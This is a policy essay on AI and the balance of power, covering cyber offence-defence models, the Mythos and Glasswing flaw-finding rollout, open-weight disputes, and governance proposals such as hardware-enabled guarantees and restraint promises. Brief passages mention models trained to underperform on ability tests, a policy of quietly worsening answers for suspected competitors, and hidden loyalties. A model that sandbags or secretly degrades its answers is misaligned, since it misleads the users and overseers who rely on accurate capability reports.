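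If it is true, a balance among several states would not be enough. Each could try to police its own territory, but one lax government could let an attacker work undisturbed. The world might need much stronger global governance and, in the worst cases, constant surveillance of everyone. Those powers would also be ideal for a dictator, so people who fear an AI monopoly have good reason to look for another solution. For some technologies, narrower controls might work. Bostrom suggests, for example, having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

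### Developing defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to reduce the danger without a central authority. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that people should speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He calls this d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralisation or democracy. If attacks rarely succeed, nobody has to decide who is trustworthy enough to hold powerful tools.

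*Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, an operating-system core that keeps its parts separate and gives each one only the access it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part cannot take over the rest. Mathematicians have proved that this separation holds, and a vehicle system built on seL4 withstood hackers in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper also suggests that the US National Security Agency should disclose the software flaws it has collected so that companies can fix them.

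Developing defences first is harder when the same research also helps attackers. A tool that helps a bank find flaws in its security can help a thief find them too. Some dangers may have no affordable defence, and Bostrom thinks nuclear explosions could be one of them.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies have seldom shifted the advantage between attackers and defenders by much, which gives some hope that defenders can keep up. The debate rests partly on deaths in conflict, and a reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that these do not measure that advantage. Deaths can stay low because attacking is hard or because nobody wants to attack.

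### When more investment helps the attacker

The offence-defence balance is how hard attacking is compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it can change just because both sides invest more. A wall along half a border achieves little, because an invader can go round it, while a wall along the whole border may be far more than twice as useful. Before the Second World War, France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap.

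They apply the same reasoning to zero days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If the two search independently, the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws. The table shows what happens in a program with ten flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column changes the model by assuming that the defender fixes only a fifth of the flaws it finds.

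| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.0 |

In the original model, better search tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. If the defender fixes fewer than half of the flaws it finds, every improvement in search helps the attacker.

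Having more attackers also makes the defender's job harder. If ten attackers each independently find half the flaws, together they will find almost every flaw the defender has missed. But AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, in which case the defender's fixes remove more of the flaws attackers know about. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime.

Defence does not always win in the end. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, 4 per cent of the missiles get through. That averages 0.4 missiles in an attack of ten and four in an attack of a hundred, and a ship can fire only so many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect larger missile attacks to keep favouring the attacker.

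### What defenders did with Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave it only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

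Anthropic's partners found flaws quickly, but repairs went more slowly. Anthropic reported in May that partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Between April and July, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

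| What the count covers | Found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Flaws that partners and Anthropic had found, as published in October | about 135,000 | over 9,300 |
| Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings, 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

None of these gives a reliable repair rate. The October figures come from only 33 organisations (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*), and fewer than half of the surveyed partners said how many flaws they had fixed (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). The ledger probably misses many fixes, since it listed 202 in September while Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The security expert Bruce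 Schneier found the data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for releasing so few details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

Still, every count points to a large backlog. In the eight weeks to 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, but the figures are Anthropic's.

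Repairs are limited by how fast people can work, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Many of the reported flaws also turned out to be less important than they looked. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports.

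Companies that repair their own code have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and business customers used a weaker Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. In August it launched a $35 million fund for open-source security.

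### From a fix to a safe computer

A software fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious Linux flaw that developers had fixed by mid-October. At the end of the month, two major Linux suppliers still listed their versions as vulnerable. Attackers can also learn where the flaw was from the published fix. The AI model Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

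Governments and large criminal groups can now afford to search for software flaws. In October an unreleased OpenAI model found 2,300 possible flaws in Linux, and the company's system reproduced 1,700 of them. The work cost about $1.2 million. During the search, other contributors fixed more than 100 flaws of the same general kind.

Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. This may mean that AI tools find many of the same flaws, an overlap that Garfinkel and Dafoe expect to favour defenders. But the reports may simply have waited so long that other people found the flaws first.

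So far, criminals seem to have made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Todd reports that attackers have exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, about the same rate as for all flaws. These figures are mildly reassuring, but they cover only flaws that defenders found and attacks that someone noticed. They would miss any flaws that an attacker with a model as good as Mythos found and kept private.

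### Biology

The best direct evidence in biology comes from Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI or a group that had only the internet, and had both groups attempt a set of tasks in a real laboratory. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

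AI may still help beginners, since so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Combining results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. More importantly, the models dated from mid-2025 and are now well out of date. The results also may not apply to trained biologists, who might need help with different steps.

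Anthropic still takes the risk seriously. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the model's skill in biology as one reason for restricting access to it.

A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments have more chances to stop one than they do with a cyberattack. But if the attack succeeds, defenders have fewer remedies. A software company can send the same fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine needs testing, factories and people willing to take it. Better ventilation could protect against many diseases at once, including unknown ones, but only in buildings that already have it.

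### The open-weights dispute

These worries became a policy dispute in July 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and some US officials called for restrictions on Chinese models. Technology companies responded with a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. News Anyway reports that 32 companies and organisations soon signed, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and that Google joined a day later. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter.

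Both positions suit the companies that hold them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be "very, very bad" if one company or government controlled AI, and argued that trading liberty for safety has always been a long-term loss.

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes a position between the two. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that AI could help people develop biological weapons, but objects to a few companies deciding who may work on frontier AI. He cites a policy under which Anthropic could quietly worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. The company dropped the policy after researchers complained.

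He proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons, with enough computing power for independent scientists to work near the frontier of AI. More people could then find mistakes in AI systems, as they do in medicine and aviation. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It would give more people access, but he does not explain who would decide which of its models were too dangerous to publish, so the limit on access is unclear.

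Moonshot tried to make its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro safer before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, which cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor's 33 per cent. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out much of what it was never shown, and anyone with the weights can train it on the missing material.

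### Three ways to release a dangerous model

A developer with a model like Mythos could give it to defenders first, release it to everyone at once, or restrict it permanently to a few users. Suppose defenders need six months to fix the worst flaws, and rivals publish an equally capable model after three. Attackers would have three months to exploit the remaining flaws if defenders start first, and six if everyone starts together.

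Restricting a model with powerful hacking abilities to a few organizations looks safest only until rivals catch up, because everyone else will then face attackers without having had time to prepare. Open models are only months behind, though further behind in cybersecurity, so a developer cannot count on keeping such a capability rare. If it could, the few organizations with access would have the means to break into everyone else's systems. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies already help decide which defenders get the best tools. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle Mythos.

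Releasing the model to everyone avoids this favouritism and lets a small hospital search its software for flaws on the same day as a bank. But the hospital may have nobody to fix the flaws it finds, and an attacker needs only one. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them when something goes wrong. Selling access with safeguards is less risky. In an Anthropic test of simulated cyberattacks, the model that anyone can buy always refused the first request. The version for vetted defenders blocked 46 of 50 attempts, while the version for authorised attack testing blocked none.

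Giving defenders a head start means deciding who counts as a defender. Anthropic's programme has grown to include regional hospitals, local utilities and individual researchers, but they have to apply, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the least restricted level. Participants may also keep useful warnings to themselves. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 flaws in common Java software for customers of one programme, but other users have to wait for the public release (Help Net Security, *Java library vulnerabilities*, 2026).

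For software, a head start for defenders still seems the best of the three, if they use it to fix flaws. Glasswing's partners had seven months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and made much more progress finding flaws than fixing them. A developer could delay wider release until enough important systems have installed the fixes, instead of setting a date in advance, though a rival could still publish sooner. In biology, a head start of a few months would help much less, because defenders could not vaccinate a population or refit its buildings in that time.

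## What could keep capability balanced?

No proposed measure would balance who builds, uses and controls advanced AI all at once. Rules on companies could come soonest, because the US government has authority over all three leading ones, but they would not limit that government's own power. An agreement limiting both the United States and China could do more, but both would have to accept it, and nobody has yet built the hardware that would best verify compliance.

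The table applies the same tests to the main proposals.

| Measure | What it evens out | Who must agree | How to check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must sell any model they use | Use | US government | Inspectors inside companies | High prices, weakened versions |
| Models obey the law before their maker | Control | US government | Audits of training | Hidden loyalties, unjust laws |
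| Competition rules | Use | Government of each market | Regulators and courts | All suppliers answer to one state |
| Limits built into chips | Building or use | US, China and chip-making states | The chips, plus inspections | Tampering, secret data centres |
| Promises of restraint | Control | The leading state | Rivals watch its conduct | A later government breaks them |
| Joint lab of allied countries | Building | Its members | Members run the model themselves | It falls behind |
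| Supply-chain leverage | Use | One or more supplier states | Access continues or stops | The threat works too slowly |

### Selling what a company uses

A government could try to keep several companies equally capable, but Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange precisely and would leave each company less time for safety. She is more interested in a rule that any model a company uses internally must also be on sale to anyone outside.

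If a company uses each new model for three months before selling it, its staff have better AI than anyone else during that time. Cotra's rule would end this head start, although competitors still could not build such a model themselves. Outsiders would also learn sooner how good the best models are.

A company could evade the rule by charging a price that nobody would pay, or by selling a weaker version than the one its staff use. It could also describe months of internal work as testing, which the rule would have to allow so that companies don't sell untested models. A regulator would probably have to set standard terms of sale, like those of AT&T's transistor licence. Even then, a company with a million chips could run far more copies of its model than most customers could afford to run.

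Models like Mythos, which Anthropic first gave only to selected defenders, are the hardest case. Cotra's rule would have forced the company either to sell Mythos to everyone, including attackers, or to stop using it. An exception for dangerous models would cover the models that give a company the most power. Lawmakers could instead require sales to competitors, government agencies and independent testers, but someone would have to choose the buyers.

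### Models that obey the law

Cotra also proposes making companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive, or anyone else, to secretly train a model differently. These measures would limit what the people who have AI can do rather than spread it to more people, and they could matter even if there were only one developer.

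Both of her rules need a third party to check that companies comply. Inspectors could find out fairly easily whether staff are using an unreleased model. Finding a hidden loyalty is much harder, though the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September would be a start.

A rule that models must put the law first protects people from a company more than from a government. In the dispute with the Pentagon, the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons came from Anthropic's own terms. A model that put the law first might have had to drop any of those limits the law did not also impose. A government that controlled the legislature could also change the law and let the models enforce it.

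### Competition rules

Competition policy can stop the leading companies from merging and make it easier for customers to leave them. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) asks which policies would help when nobody knows how the market will develop. He describes four possible markets, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much it costs to build a competitive model.

If models are cheap to build and interchangeable, many companies can supply them. If they are interchangeable but expensive, a few very large companies sell much the same product, as in the oil industry. If they are cheap but differ, separate leaders may emerge in fields where companies have valuable private data. The market comes closest to an AI monopoly when models are expensive and the best are clearly better than the rest. Companies that supply chips and computing power do well in all four cases, so a regulator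 who looked only at models could miss the power building up among those suppliers.

Gahntz thinks some policies would help in most of these markets: making products work together, reducing the cost of switching cloud providers, using public contracts to support alternatives, and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. For example, a health ministry could require its hospitals' software to run on models from at least two suppliers.

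These measures spread the use of AI and make it harder for a leading company to shut out new competitors the way AT&T did. But they do little to spread the ability to build frontier models, which depends on enormous data centres.

### Limits built into chips

The most ambitious proposals would build the terms of an agreement into AI chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This processor could confirm, for instance, that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block forbidden work. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip.

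Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list several ways for states to give one another "balance of power guarantees". Some don't need the new chips, but all leave something unresolved.

| Guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Cap the computing or data used for each model | Better methods still produce better models |
| Cap each side's total data-centre computing | The same, though tracking chip sales may be enough to check it |
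| Cap models' scores on tests of ability | Developers can train models to underperform |
| Share access to the leading models | Recipients can use them but not build them |
| Let each side veto the other's largest projects | A state might use its veto to extract unrelated concessions |
| Put all frontier development in one world project | Governments would have to trust it enough to give up their own |
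| Limit military build-ups, such as drone fleets | Cyberattacks need no new weapons |

Sharing access is the most interesting of these options for countries without frontier models. A model's owner could install it on another state's secure chips so that the owner could not take it back and the recipient could not copy it or remove its safeguards. The recipient could then use the model in complete privacy.

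The veto resembles MAIM, the threat to sabotage a rival's project, but it would switch chips off instead of blowing them up. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. A state that was falling behind could threaten a veto to negotiate a slower pace or a share of the technology.

Would governments keep such an agreement? Aarne and Petrie calculate that two rivals would probably do so if three things were true:

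- An uncontrolled race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.
- Each side valued winning at about 1.5 times the present balance.
- Breaking the agreement first gave a side no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning.

Arithmetic gives nearly the same threshold. Suppose the present balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a state that breaks the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning when no catastrophe occurs, it can expect 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. A catastrophe risk above about 11 per cent brings this below 1, so the state does better by staying in. But if a government thinks winning is worth three times the present balance, the risk has to exceed about 56 per cent. The agreement is therefore weakest when leaders believe AI will bring lasting dominance, which is also when the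 world would need it most.

The technical obstacles are serious too. Petrie and colleagues say the physical security and the checking methods could take several years to develop. Their devices would govern only work that needs a great deal of computing, because small stocks of ordinary chips would always escape control. A chip cannot distinguish a search for software flaws to repair from a search for flaws to exploit. Any state that can make its own AI chips could also gradually leave the arrangement by producing ordinary ones again.

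Rivals would also have to trust the devices, so inspectors could take random samples from the factory. If they examined one device in 1,000, and a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. That could discourage anyone from building a large secret data centre with altered chips. But a thief might need only one altered device to steal a model, and the same sampling would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it.

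Chips that enforce rules might be riskier than chips that only report what they are doing. If one state found a way around the rules, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and that state could refuse to sign the update that would lift the restrictions. If the chips only reported, the rivals could stop complying as soon as they noticed the cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable.

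### Promises by the leader

A state that expects to win will not want to give up its lead, but it could try to convince others that it will not use that lead to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this to reduce the danger of a preventive attack.

A government could not prove its good intentions by spending money. An aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would gladly spend as much and wait. A promise to stay peaceful is more believable if the government would lose something by breaking it. But a penalty that seems large today might look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Even a sincere president will have successors, and great power may change the president's own aims.

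Patell and Guest suggest combining many modest steps. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, though it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as one in which members of the armed forces fight for more than a week, or the president expects them to. An AI attack might fall outside that definition, because it could take only an afternoon and involve no soldiers.

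A more speculative step is to place many American AI chips in a country that Washington does not control. American companies could keep using them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked someone. There would have to be enough chips for their loss to matter, and the United States might try to take them back by force. America's enemies could also attack them. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that Iran targeted American-owned data centres in the Gulf in early 2026.

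These promises would probably not reassure a rival that was sure the United States could dominate it and wanted to. Most rivals will be less certain, so a little reassurance might be enough. In the earlier example of a mistaken attack, the attacker strikes once it puts the probability of danger above one-third. A promise that lowered this estimate from 40 to 30 per cent would prevent the attack, even if the rival still largely distrusted the promise.

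### Sharing a project, or its shares

Countries could also build frontier AI together. A project that included the United States and China would give neither country a lead over the other, but the project itself would hold an AI monopoly, so the balance of power would depend on who governed it. The Baruch Plan failed over a similar problem. A project among other countries would instead add a competitor.

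*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes a group that might include the European Union, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The United States and China have around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and catching up would probably cost too much for any one member alone. The council suggests that the group also look for cheaper routes, such as AI for robots, in case present methods reach their limits.

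In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a joint effort by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Five American technology companies are spending about six times that annual amount in 2026, though not all of it on frontier models. The democracies could afford this, but they might still end up with a model a year behind.

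Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* cites two encouraging precedents for a joint AI lab. European countries created Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers, and CERN let them share the cost of particle physics. But airliners stay in service for decades, and CERN doesn't sell products. A joint AI lab would have to release a better product every few months, so its members would have to settle disagreements, such as where to put the data centres, much faster.

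Bostrom has suggested sharing ownership instead. Under his "open global investment" model, companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. This would be easier to start than a treaty project because the companies already exist. It would spread the profits, though mostly to those with money to invest, but not the ability to build AI. Foreign shareholders would still depend on the government of the country where the company operates.

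### What dependent countries can do

Middle powers are states with substantial resources that build no frontier models of their own and depend on American or Chinese ones. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast AI advances and how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives. These two variables give four scenarios: Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

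In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. The leading companies have learned to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and motive to restrict its best models. A middle power's best chance may be to control something the United States needs. The gap is also large in Tiered Access, where a country would want a secure place among the favoured customers.

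If cheap models are nearly as good as the best, losing access to the best matters less. A country then gains most by using AI widely, much as Ding argues about earlier technologies. Fast progress gives it less time to adapt. Late 2026 has features of more than one scenario, since progress is fast but the gap between cheap models and the best looks much larger on some tests than on others.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think leverage over the supply chain would be useful in almost every future, and most useful in those worst for middle powers. The usual example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. But El Financiero's *La soberanía en materia de IA es una ilusión* points out that ASML's best machines use German optics and light sources from a subsidiary incorporated in the United States. A Dutch government that tried to use ASML against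 Washington would rely on American parts to do it.

Supply-chain threats also work slowly. A country that withheld chip-making machines would mainly delay factories due to open years later, while the United States can cut off a model in a day. The threat is stronger if several suppliers act together, or if they also stop repairing existing machines. El Financiero describes a framework of 137 components in the AI supply chain and finds that policymakers overlook about a third of it, so some countries may have leverage they have not noticed.

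Another approach is for middle powers to become valued allies. A Forethought newsletter argues that the United States needs them to beat China, so they should help and insist on continued access to frontier AI in return. The newsletter admits that this access would be hard to secure. This is the commitment problem again, because once the United States had won, it would no longer need their help and could break its promise. Middle powers would do better to ask for things that Washington cannot easily take back, such as data centres on their own soil.

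The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to a related proposal for Europe to combine its industrial expertise with American models, arguing in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that closer integration with American labs would leave Europe more dependent on them. Her objection is strongest where only the European side would find it hard to leave. A factory that has rebuilt its production around one company's model has little leverage over that company. It has more if the company cannot improve its models without the factory's data, because the company then has some reason to keep it as a customer.

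### The June cut-off, replayed

Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June, and the company responded by suspending access for everyone, according to The Indian Express' *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*. The curbs ended on 1 July. One way to compare measures for keeping capability balanced is to ask how much each would have helped a hospital in Poland that used Fable 5.

Cotra's sales rule would not have kept the hospital connected, because the government, not the company, ordered the cut-off. If the rule had still applied to Anthropic's own staff during the cut-off, the company would have had to stop using the models too, which would have given it a stronger reason to press for a quick settlement. A model trained to obey the law would have made no difference unless the order was illegal.

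Easier switching would have helped in part. The hospital could have moved to Google's models, which the restrictions did not cover, or to an open-weight model. But Washington could have added Google to the order. As the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) puts it, whoever has legal authority over a company has authority over its model, "wherever in the world it runs".

Shared access is the only measure here that would have preserved the same model, because a copy of Fable 5 on secure Polish chips would have kept working. The United States would have had to agree in advance to give up its power to withdraw the model, and it might have refused for the same reason it issued the order, a fear of cyberattacks. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might be designed to stop working without a regular update, perhaps every three months. If Washington could withhold the update,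 Poland could have relied on the model for a few weeks but not for a year.

A promise not to threaten other countries' survival would not have covered a brief loss of service. A joint lab would have given its members their own model, though perhaps a weaker one. It could also have hired the foreign researchers at American labs whom the order covered, according to Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?*.

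Supply-chain leverage might have failed for the simpler reason that a threat cannot deter a government that forgets about it. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home, used export controls because they were quick, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Leverage could still have helped allies negotiate after losing access, or persuaded Washington to consult them before the next order. Leicht prefers leverage and access deals to building a rival model, but thinks they will not work in every scenario.

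### Which measures slow a race?

Mutual vetoes and caps on computing would slow a race directly if both sides complied. A single world project would remove the rivals. Promises of restraint could slow the race indirectly, because a follower that feels safe has less reason to cut corners. But such promises do not require the leader to slow down.

A joint lab of allied countries would probably speed up the race, since it would have to hurry to catch up and the leaders might hurry to stay ahead. A plan to help the United States beat China would probably speed it up too. Chatham House sees a similar trade-off in a more diverse AI market. Such a market would give the dominant companies and countries less power over everyone else, but dangerous capabilities would spread more easily and governments would be less likely to agree on common rules.

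Competition rules could speed up the race or slow it down. If customers can switch in a day, a company that pauses for a month loses more of them, but winning is also worth less because the winner can't lock customers in. Cotra's sales rule could also work either way, because it makes being first less valuable but gives competitors a better model to distil and use in their own research.

Lawmakers could reduce that problem by combining her rule with Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one. If the model went on sale at the start of the waiting period and the rule applied to every American developer, none of them could use the model to get ahead in the meantime. The waiting period would not bind Chinese companies, though, and they could spend it distilling the model.
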